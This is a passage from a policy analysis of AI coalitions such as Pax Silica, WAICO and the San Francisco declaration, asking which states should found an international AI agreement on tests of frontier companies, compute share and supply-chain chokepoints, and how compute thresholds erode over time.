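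If China is a founder, a reasonable bargain would be for Taiwan to accept inspections in return for two rights, but no vote. The council would have to consult Taiwan before changing any rule on chip factories, and Taiwan could challenge the council's decision before a tribunal, as it can under the 1971 agreement. Beijing would dislike both rights, but Taiwan could refuse to open its factories without them, and the founders would find it hard to count the world's AI chips without that access.

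## Which states have AI coalitions admitted in practice?

Governments have mostly chosen AI partners based on trust and willingness to join. In Pax Silica, the main American-led group, about twenty of the 26 member states have no frontier AI company, no large share of the world's compute and no chokepoint. No AI coalition launched in 2025 or 2026 includes both the United States and China.

The best place to start is an American export rule, because Washington takes a real risk when it lets a country buy unlimited AI chips. It risks almost nothing when another country signs a non-binding declaration, so a list of signatories is weaker evidence.

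### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted every country by how freely it could buy advanced AI chips.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
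| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states | Capped |
| Bottom | China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes | Effectively none |

The basic cap for a country in the middle tier was a total processing performance of 790 million through 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s

A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Large cloud companies based in top-tier countries could build beyond the caps, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

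The four small and mid-sized economies with the strongest chokepoint claims (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) were all in the top tier, but so were Ireland and New Zealand, which control nothing comparable. The rule sorted countries by whether Washington trusted them to keep chips away from China, so a place in the top tier doesn't show that a country is needed.

The ranking left 17 of the EU's 27 members outside the top tier, and the European Commission objected on the day it was announced. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. A published list of AI powers is likely to draw the same reaction from the states that narrowly miss inclusion.

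### The first seven members of Pax Silica

Pax Silica began seven months later, on 12 December 2025. US officials presented it as a partnership among countries that host the world's most advanced technology companies. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories to the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

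Four of them have at least a partial claim under the tests used so far. The United States passes all three, Japan and South Korea control chokepoints, and Britain is home to Google DeepMind. Israel and Singapore fit the official description reasonably well, since Israel designs chips and networking equipment for Nvidia and Singapore has many chip factories. Australia doesn't fit it, since its obvious contribution is lithium and rare earths.

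So minerals counted from the beginning, and the *Pax Silica Declaration* allows for that. It invites cooperation on mineral refining, transport and energy as well as on frontier models, computing and semiconductors. It refers to "trusted partners" without defining them and has no admission test, voting rule or procedure for joining, which left Washington free to admit almost anyone.

The Carnegie Endowment sees the initiative as the front end of an effort to promote the American "technology stack", meaning American chips, cloud services and models used together. It disagrees with commentators who expected a club whose members would use their chokepoints against outsiders, pointing out that the declaration mentions semiconductors only once and is mostly about AI. Carnegie's reading explains the later members much better, because a sales effort benefits from every new country, while a club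 for enforcing chokepoints should stay small.

### From chips to copper and canals

| Signed | States | Most obvious contribution |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel | AI models, chips and chipmaking inputs, with minerals from Australia |
| January and February 2026 | Qatar, UAE, India | Capital and energy from the Gulf, engineers and mineral processing from India |
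| March to May 2026 | Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway | Telecoms equipment and electricity from the Nordic countries, nickel and industrial land from the Philippines |
| June and July 2026 | Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy, Kazakhstan, Argentina, Chile, Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Paraguay | Lithography from the Netherlands and Germany, minerals from Kazakhstan, Argentina and Chile, shipping through Panama |

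The EU also signed in June, in the same week as the Dutch.

Several of these states make sense as members if the goal is to cover a whole supply chain. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026) notes that the Philippines joined with a planned industrial zone of 4,000 acres. Panama is getting a pilot project to modernise ports and customs. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, suggests that the project's real-time cargo tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. If that works, a country with no AI industry could be useful to an inspection agency.

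Others are harder to explain. Costa Rica's best-known link to the chip industry was an Intel plant, but in 2025 Intel announced it would move the plant's assembly and testing work to Asia. Paraguay has plenty of hydroelectric power but few data centres to use it. No obvious part of AI production depends on El Salvador. Political alignment is probably part of the reason, since some of these countries have governments friendly to the Trump administration.

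Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, calls it "backward and counterproductive" in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026) for every country to build its own computers and models. He seems to want partners that contribute what they already have and get the rest from their allies. Partners use similar language. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to "like-minded countries" in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), and the European Commission refers to "trusted allies and partners".

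The membership test hardly changed on paper, because the founding text already covered minerals and energy, but the choice of members changed a good deal. Most of the first seven had an important technology industry, while most of the twelve that signed in June and July did not. The Netherlands and Germany, the two clearest exceptions among the twelve, joined after Qatar and the Philippines, so Washington can't have been admitting states in order of how hard they were to replace.

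Published totals differ. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported Helberg's figure of 22 at the June summit, Asia Society counted 24 that month, and ITIF counted 25 by August. Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, though Taiwan has attended without signing. Adding up the individual accessions gives 26 states and the EU by the end of July. Helberg's 22 fits that count if he left out the EU and three states that signed the same week.

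The Netherlands became a "non-signing partner" on 17 December 2025 and signed only in June 2026, so accounts differ on which year it joined.

Looser forms of membership also exist. Estonia became an observer in June, according to *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), from Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A separate statement on "AI opportunity", signed by 35 governments, does little more than express a shared vision.

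### The San Francisco declaration

A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE.

These ten states were the first to sign the original declaration. None of the sixteen that joined later took part, and neither did the EU. The United States may have wanted to begin with the partners it had worked with longest. The group was meant to protect sensitive technology, but it started without the Netherlands or Taiwan. The Dutch government was fighting the MATCH Act in Washington that same month, which probably hurt its chances of being included.

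Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the ten signatories defined sensitive technologies broadly, as software, materials, components, knowledge and production processes whose transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. They also planned five working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in strategic sectors, supply-chain security, investment hubs and resilient infrastructure. The declaration creates no legal obligations, and any new trade restriction would need a later decision by each government.

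This ten-state group is closer to a founding coalition than the 26-state group, because ten governments with working groups can draft rules. But six of the ten (Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) fail all three tests, since they have no frontier AI company, no chokepoint like the Dutch one and far less than 5% of the world's compute.

The San Francisco group's membership also departs from the 2025 Diffusion Rule's ranking of countries by trust. Half the group (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the rule's middle tier, countries whose chip purchases the US had planned to cap less than two years earlier.

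Even now, membership doesn't mean that Washington trusts a state with chips. Singapore signed on 15 November. Four days later, the Commerce Department's new licensing rule for advanced chips singled out five countries, including Singapore. American officials apparently saw no contradiction in drafting security policy with Singapore while worrying that chips might leak through it. The two may be compatible, since it makes sense to include a country where chips go missing in an agreement on tracking them.

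### Can a state join both sides?

In August, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter that would bar members of Pax Silica from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The letter was addressed to the 35 governments that had signed the AI opportunity statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it read, according to the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The letter did not mention China, but an American official confirmed that Beijing's rival organisation was the target. Reuters could not establish when Washington intended to send the letter or whether the wording might change first.

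Kazakhstan had prompted the alarm by joining both Pax Silica and the Chinese body. American officials had praised its critical minerals in June, while the title of the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* emphasises the infrastructure the country hoped to build. bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reported that the threat drew criticism from Kazakhstan and from Uzbekistan, which belongs to the Chinese body but also wants closer ties with Washington.

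Kazakhstan's membership of both organisations seems more likely to show that neither yet asks much of its members than that its minerals give it bargaining power. Joining both would be difficult if either required members to stop trading with the other side.

An exclusivity rule would be reasonable for a coalition formed to compete with China, but it would defeat the purpose of a coalition formed to limit dangerous training everywhere. The latter needs China to open its data centres to inspection, and it would benefit from members that both superpowers are willing to talk to.

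### India as a candidate

India was not among the first seven signatories, and the opposition Congress party mocked Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government for it. India signed ten weeks later, on 20 February 2026, during the AI summit it was hosting in New Delhi. According to Asia Society, India brought chip-design talent, capacity to process critical minerals, and political weight as a member of the Quad, its security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia.

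India does poorly on the three tests. None of the fifty top-ranked models mentioned earlier is Indian. The government's subsidised computing programme had about 38,000 processors by late 2025, which would be roughly 0.2% of the world's compute even if every one matched an H100. Private data centres add more. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion, gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam, but one gigawatt would still be well short of the 1.7 gigawatts needed for a 5% share at the end of 2026.

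India's best claim to a chokepoint is its chip engineers. By a common estimate, about a fifth of the world's chip designers work there, many of them for American companies. Losing them suddenly would delay new chips. But the Indian government would struggle to use this as leverage, because the companies could gradually move projects to other offices and India would lose the jobs. An engineer's skill is also much easier to move than a factory that makes EUV machines.

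India's stronger argument is its size. It has more people than any other country and is one of the largest markets for AI services. If India helped write the first rules, other developing countries would probably find them easier to accept. India had a similar case at the International Labour Organization a century ago, where it won a seat partly because leaving out so large a country looked absurd.

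That is a good reason to want India as a member, but it doesn't make India an AI power in the sense of a state the others cannot do without. A coalition could start without India if it limited only the largest training runs, but India's absence would be a serious problem if the coalition wanted common rules for how people use AI.

If the Carnegie Endowment is right about promoting the American stack, Washington may also value India mainly as a customer. Membership would then give India access to technology but little influence over the rules.

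### Objections from Europe and the Philippines

When the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, some European policymakers and analysts also warned that membership could weaken the EU's control over export rules and chip policy. Supporters replied that joining would make European supply chains more resilient.

France hasn't signed for itself, but the Commission's signature covers the whole EU. Germany and Italy also signed individually. The French government has argued for years that Europe should depend less on American technology, so France was never an obvious candidate for an initiative whose chief organiser calls digital sovereignty a trap.

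In May, the head of the Philippine agency developing the industrial zone said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. Protests against Pax Silica followed in Manila. A host country may be glad to join a coalition but still refuse the powers that the coalition's leader wants on its territory. An agency with inspectors would face the same difficulty.

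Bean also reports the complaint that membership is inconsistent because it excludes Canada and Mexico. Canada attended the first summit as a guest. It had been in the Diffusion Rule's top tier, along with seven other partners that have not signed the Pax Silica declaration: Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland, New Zealand, Spain and Taiwan.

### China's open alternative

Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 founding members. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) describes WAICO and Pax Silica as competing world orders with very different visions.

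China presents WAICO as open to any country and contrasts it with clubs of like-minded states. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the San Francisco group an "exclusive small circle". It argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and make American companies lose their markets.

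The openness is at least partly real. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, yet its Ministry of Digital Development and Information told parliament in September that Singapore had received an invitation from the Chinese side (*MDDI's Response to PQ on Singapore's Position*, 2026). Washington has made no comparable offer to China.

WAICO's open membership avoids the argument about who qualifies, but it doesn't bring in the states a limit on AI would need. In August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, so Pax Silica members Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain were not known to have joined WAICO. The United States has not joined WAICO either, and Taiwan could hardly join a body led by Beijing. China was therefore probably the only WAICO member that passed any of the three tests. It passes the compute test and, with a twelve-month cutoff,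 the company test, and its near-monopoly on primary gallium gives it a chokepoint.

WAICO could still be important for spreading technology. Xi has used it to promote Chinese open-weight models, which members can run without permission from an American company. But an agency built on WAICO could not inspect American data centres, just as one built on Pax Silica could not inspect Chinese ones.

### Attempts by other states

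Several governments have tried to start international initiatives without waiting for the United States or China. Norway and Finland produced a joint paper, and in September 2026 Canada proposed an international body for "technology stability". None of the three passes any of the tests. Membership in Pax Silica has not stopped Norway and Finland from pursuing other forums.

The Canadian name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. If Canada has that board in mind, the board's membership is a relevant precedent. It includes every G20 country plus Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland, which all have important financial sectors. An AI version could include the large economies and add small ones with important chip industries. Hong Kong's seat shows that such a body can include a territory, but Hong Kong has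 Beijing's approval, which Taiwan would not get.

France's main effort is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have AI systems tested by outsiders "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

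By letting companies sign, a coalition can get commitments from them even if their government has not joined. France and Canada cannot regulate OpenAI's training in the United States, but OpenAI can make promises to them directly. Those promises depend on the company's willingness to keep them, though, and an American order like the one to Anthropic in June could override them.

Britain wants to include the superpowers. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

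The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, India and Saudi Arabia, so it covers the three tests better than any of the purpose-built coalitions. Britain persuaded both the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, which is an encouraging precedent. But that declaration committed them to little, and the G20 normally works by consensus, so a compact that all its members could accept might be as weak as the Paris Call.

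The Netherlands isn't a G20 member, but the EU represents it there and Britain could invite it as a guest. Taiwan has no similar way to take part as long as China is a member.

### The coalitions compared

The table applies the tests to each group's members, leaving the American and Chinese chokepoints out of the last-but-one column.

| Group | Members | Frontier AI company | 5% of world compute | Other chokepoint states | Main basis for membership |
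|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, top tier | United States and 18 partners | United States, partly Britain | United States | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, indirectly Germany | Trust with chips |
| Pax Silica | 26 states and the EU | United States, partly Britain | United States | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, indirectly Germany | Useful inputs and political alignment |
| San Francisco declaration | 10 states | United States, partly Britain | United States | Japan, South Korea | Early membership of Pax Silica |
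| WAICO | 29 founding states | China | China | None known | Willingness to join |
| Norwegian, Finnish and Canadian initiatives | The three sponsors | None | None | None | Readiness to act first |
| Paris Call | 6 states and 10 companies | No superpower, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed themselves | None | Not a condition of signing | Willingness to make voluntary promises |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | G20 members | United States and China, partly Britain | United States and China | Japan, South Korea, indirectly Germany | Size of economy and regional balance |

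Taiwan is in only one of these groups, the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. The US government wrote that list alone, so no other government had to sign a document alongside Taiwan or justify doing so to Beijing.

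## What lists do the criteria produce, and how long would they hold?

The United States and China qualify under nearly every rule. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan qualify only if the rule gives weight to what a state supplies, and most other candidates don't qualify. No AI coalition launched in 2025 or 2026 resembles any of these lists, because governments chose their partners mainly on trust. A fixed computing-power threshold would admit many more states within about two years, while most of the suppliers could keep their places into the 2030s.

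### Scoring fifteen candidates

The scores below are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them. A state passes the company test if its government could stop a worldwide release by a developer no more than twelve months behind the frontier. It passes the compute test if at least 5% of the world's AI computing power is on its territory. It passes the chokepoint test if it supplies something other states could not replace soon enough to matter.

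| Candidate | Frontier AI company | 5% of world compute | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, 72% | Yes, chipmaking parts and software |
| China | Yes | Yes, about 10% | Yes, gallium |
| United Kingdom | Partly, through Google DeepMind | No | No |
| France | No, Mistral is too far behind | No | No |
| Germany | No | No | Partly, through ASML's mirrors and lasers |
| Netherlands | No | No | Yes, EUV machines |
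| Japan | No | No | Yes, chip materials and coating machines |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes, high-bandwidth memory |
| Taiwan | No | No | Yes, chip production and packaging |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No |
| India | No | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | No |
| Singapore | No | No | No |
| Canada | No, Cohere is too far behind | No | No |

The compute column is partly guesswork, because nobody has a reliable ranking of the states below China. One of them could hold 5%, though probably none does. Israel's score on chokepoints is also debatable. Engineers there design chips and networking equipment for Nvidia, but Nvidia is an American company and could move the work elsewhere, just as foreign chip companies could move their design work out of India.

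### Five rules and their lists

Applying the removal test requires an agreement to enforce. In this example, the agreement limits large training runs everywhere and tracks new AI chips from the factory onwards.

| Rule | Founders on present figures |
|---|---|
| Any one test | United States, China, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
| At least two tests | United States, China |
| Smallest group with 80% of world compute | United States, China |
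| Smallest group with 90% of world compute | United States, China and an uncertain number of others |
| Removal test | United States, China, Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, with Japan borderline |

If partial passes count, Britain and Germany join the any-one-test list, bringing it to eight states. The two-test list stays the same, and China could fail any one test and remain on it by passing the other two. China might fail the company test if that test had a six-month limit.

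A less obvious weakness of the two-test rule is that it in effect counts one advantage twice. A developer near the frontier needs many chips, so a state that passes the company test will often pass the compute test too. The rule also gives a specialised supplier no credit for being irreplaceable. The Netherlands would need a frontier company or 5% of the world's chips to qualify, although neither would make ASML's machines harder to replace.

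### Why 80% gives two states and 90% doesn't

On the location figures, the arithmetic for an 80% rule is simple:

72% + 10% = 82%

The margin is only two points. Because estimates of chip smuggling are uncertain, China's share could be as low as 7%. The two states would then hold 79%, and the coalition would need a third founder.

To meet a 90% rule, the coalition would need another eight percentage points, and the data can't show which states would supply them. If the next-largest hosts each had about 1%, it would take eight more states, making ten founders. The other six G7 members together have a little under 6% in the supercomputer data, so adding all of them would bring the total only to about 88%. The coalition would then need a host outside the G7, perhaps Malaysia or the UAE.

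Other counts give a shorter list. In the cluster data that Visuals for Humans used, the United States and China together have 88.4%, so adding one or two more hosts might be enough to reach 90%. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90%, in which case no third state would be needed. A 90% rule could therefore produce between two and about ten founders.

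A coverage rule could also exclude China just because the United States had more chips. If the American share rose to 80%, the smallest group with 80% of the world's compute would be the United States alone, and its share is already close to 90% if you count the foreign chips it controls through export licences. China would lose its seat even if its own stock were growing fast, and the remaining founder couldn't inspect any Chinese data centres. A coverage rule should therefore also admit any state that holds a minimum share, whatever the others hold.

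### Removing one state at a time

The removal test is whether the other founders could still enforce the rules if one state stayed outside the agreement, refused inspectors and sold to any buyer.

Without the United States, they plainly couldn't. Without China, they could still withhold chips and equipment from it, and Epoch AI estimated in October that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But a supply shock wouldn't necessarily stop training. Epoch AI also found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. The other states could slow Chinese developers down, but they couldn't verify that any of those developers had stopped training.

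Taiwan and South Korea meet the criteria because, without them, inspectors would lose track of most new AI chips and about four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands is a somewhat weaker case because the United States could block many of ASML's sales. However, only Dutch law could give inspectors access to the company's factory and service records.

Japan is harder to place. The danger to the agreement is that it would keep selling to outsiders. If it stopped supplying everyone, chip production would eventually halt, which would hurt the founders but wouldn't break a limit on AI. Japan's sales of EUV photoresist to outsiders would do less damage while the Dutch were members, because the photoresist is of little use without an EUV machine. But Japan also sells equipment that helps Chinese factories make chips without EUV, so the founders could leave it out only if they trusted it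 to keep its present export controls.

The Gulf states fail the test, though less clearly than Israel or Singapore. Epoch AI judged in April that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the world's build-up of computing power, though it could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment. So the founders could manage without Gulf money and use the UAE's need for new chips to press it to open its data centres to inspectors.

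Testing states one by one can miss a danger they pose together. Leaving out one small host might be tolerable, but leaving out every host except the United States and China would put about 18% of the world's AI compute beyond the inspectors' reach. The other hosts need to join as ordinary members, even if none needs to be a founder.

### Whose place depends on the rule

The choice of rule matters most to the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which qualify under the any-one-test rule and the removal test but not under the two-test rule or the 80% rule. The same is true of Japan, except that it may not qualify under the removal test. Britain's and Germany's inclusion depends on whether a partial pass counts. France, Canada, India, Singapore and the Gulf states could qualify only under a 90% compute rule, if at all.

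The result of the removal test also depends on the agreement's purpose. If the founders dropped chip tracking and only agreed to limit their own largest training runs, the list would shrink to the United States and China. Those two would need the suppliers again as soon as they tried to stop a third country from catching up.

### How soon would a fixed threshold admit everyone?

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A state that keeps pace multiplies its stock by almost eleven in two years:

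3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 10.9

Growth in AI computing power has slowed since the surge of 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that rate, a state would need about two and a half years to increase its stock tenfold.

Suppose that the founders had set a threshold of one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when that was about 5% of the world's total. The time a smaller state needs to reach it is:

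years = ln(threshold ÷ present stock) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents. If they were full and the UAE's stock then grew as fast as the world's, that stock would pass one million in 14 months at the faster growth rate or 18 months at the slower one, with no change in the UAE's share of the world's compute. Any other host of similar size would qualify at about the same time.

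A million H100-equivalents is already a modest amount for one large supplier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, double its shipments in the previous quarter.

The choice of unit also affects these results. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares ordinary 8-bit computing capacity, which grew 2.6 times in a year, with the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the connections between chips. A state with the newest chips would look stronger on Li's measure than on a count of H100-equivalents. That count is probably good enough for a limit on training, but an agreement about how many AI agents a state can run would need a measure closer to Li's.

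### The same model for less computing

Thresholds also lose their meaning because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then described each model with an equation:

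capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared large and small models that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

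e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At this rate, training a model that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. The table compares this rate with the older estimate, threefold a year, that Scher and colleagues cited. The chip counts assume a training run of 100 days at 40% of peak speed.

| Years later | Operations needed, at 3 times a year | H100s | Operations needed, at 6 times a year | H100s |
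|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,800 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,900 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,300 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 810 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 140 |

At the faster rate, a site near the size threshold in the American rule on Chinese customers could do the run after two years. After three years, the run would need little more than the 100 or so H100s that Scher and colleagues expect to be hard to find. An inspection agency would have to look in many more countries each year to detect the same model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either cover a large amount of computing from the start or keep expanding.

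The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues found anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, depending on the model family, and they assumed that progress is equally fast at every scale of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that the pace may vary with scale because some techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique barely improves efficiency at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25.

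In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found slower progress at small scale. They trained models with up to 10^19 operations, using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 1.9 times as efficient each year. The experiment leaves out companies' secret methods and everything after pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), so it probably understates progress at the frontier. But it suggests that small clusters won't become dangerous quite as fast as the right-hand side of the table implies.

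### What Anthropic disclosed

A limit of 10^26 operations already looks too high, given new evidence from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer operations than that, as covered in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to fast progress in algorithms.

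Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation and to affect the company more than most competitors, which makes the advice more credible. But if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, that decline would offset the tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months.

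backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum note, calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power, because dangerous training may soon fit on clusters that nobody monitors. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26. Both points seem right. The very largest runs may still need a huge site, but a treaty that watches only those would miss much of what matters.

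### Do the suppliers' places last longer?

South Korea has the least secure place among the four suppliers, since its hold on memory chips could weaken from about 2028. The other three should keep their positions at least until the 2030s. A list based on chokepoints would therefore need far fewer changes than one based on a fixed amount of computing power.

But their power over AI may fade sooner than their monopolies. A supplier can withhold new chips, but better algorithms make existing chips more useful. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a year later those chips could do training that would previously have required 12 million. The Netherlands would still be the only country making EUV machines, but withholding them would do less to stop a particular dangerous model.

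Having a frontier company also becomes a weaker criterion as AI abilities spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Keeping the list current

The simplest method is a review at fixed intervals. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a review conference every three years, which is too slow for a compute threshold. In that time the world's stock of compute would grow about 16-fold at the recent rate and 36-fold at the older one. A yearly count would be better, and it should use a copy of the data frozen on a set date. Stanford HAI warns that the database behind its model counts keeps gaining older models, so a published total for a past year can change.

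Governments could game a yearly count by moving chips in just before it, or by persuading the compilers to include sites that don't exist yet. The Federal Reserve included such sites in a chart of planned clusters, and assigned smaller projects with no stated completion date to 2030. This is reasonable in a forecast, but a membership rule that did the same would reward every government that announced a data centre without saying when it would open. Several unannounced counts a year, limited to chips that are running, would remove most of the incentive to game the count.

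Under a relative threshold, such as 5% of the world's compute, a state needs more compute to qualify as the total grows. The planned Abu Dhabi campus, for example, could hold about 6 million H100-equivalents with today's chips, or 30% of the world's total at the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.5-fold each year, the same capacity would be about 2% of it at the end of 2028.

However, a falling share doesn't make a state less dangerous. If China's computing power doubled every year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would fall from 10% to 5% in a little over three years. China would then lose its seat despite having more than eight times as much as it has now. A relative threshold also gives the United States influence over who qualifies, because refusing export licences could keep a rival below 5%. The founders could reduce both problems by using the share to admit new states but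 removing a member only when it could no longer carry out a training run that the agreement restricts.

### Moving the headquarters

If the rule assigns companies and chips to the state where their owner is registered, a government can gain or lose a place through a change of ownership or registration. The United Arab Emirates could lose its place if G42 were sold to American owners, for example. A small state could also use tax breaks to attract a frontier developer's head office. The developer might not have to move any hardware, since Epoch AI points out that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use.

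Founders can prevent this by counting chips in the country where they are located and assigning each company to the government that could stop its next release. A company registered in Singapore would count as American if its staff, model weights and parent company were in California.

A chokepoint rule would encourage a different kind of gaming. Taiwan would have a reason to keep advanced packaging at home, and the Netherlands to discourage ASML from licensing its technology abroad, because either could lose its seat if a second source emerged. Buyers would have the opposite incentive and might pay for a second source partly to remove a founder. The founders might accept some of this, but they should avoid a rule that makes the chip supply more fragile.

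### A panel or a vote

An expert panel could respond to changes that no formula anticipated. The recent argument over pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, shows why that might be useful. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using this loss as a basis for common limits on AI development. Kaplan replied, citing Anthropic's own figures, that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because the company had improved later training. A limit on loss alone would push developers to do more of that training, which could make models less safe.

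Anthropic proposes combining several measures, including the finished model's abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring and how far AI takes part in developing its successors. A panel could similarly judge states by their chips in operation, developers and irreplaceable supplies together. But governments would lobby over how much each factor counts, as they did at the International Labour Organization, so it would be worth following Gretschaninow's advice to have one body choose the measures and another apply them.

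The panel would also depend on companies for its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an unusually well-informed attempt to find out how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. A panel would need to know this because faster research would make every compute threshold obsolete sooner. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A government that had just lost its seat would hardly accept a decision based on evidence it couldn't see.

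Existing founders can vote on membership without any data, and they can consider things that are hard to measure, such as whether a government keeps its promises. But they can also vote to protect their own interests. If admission required consensus, Beijing could refuse South Korea until Washington accepted a state that China preferred, and no founder would vote to remove itself.

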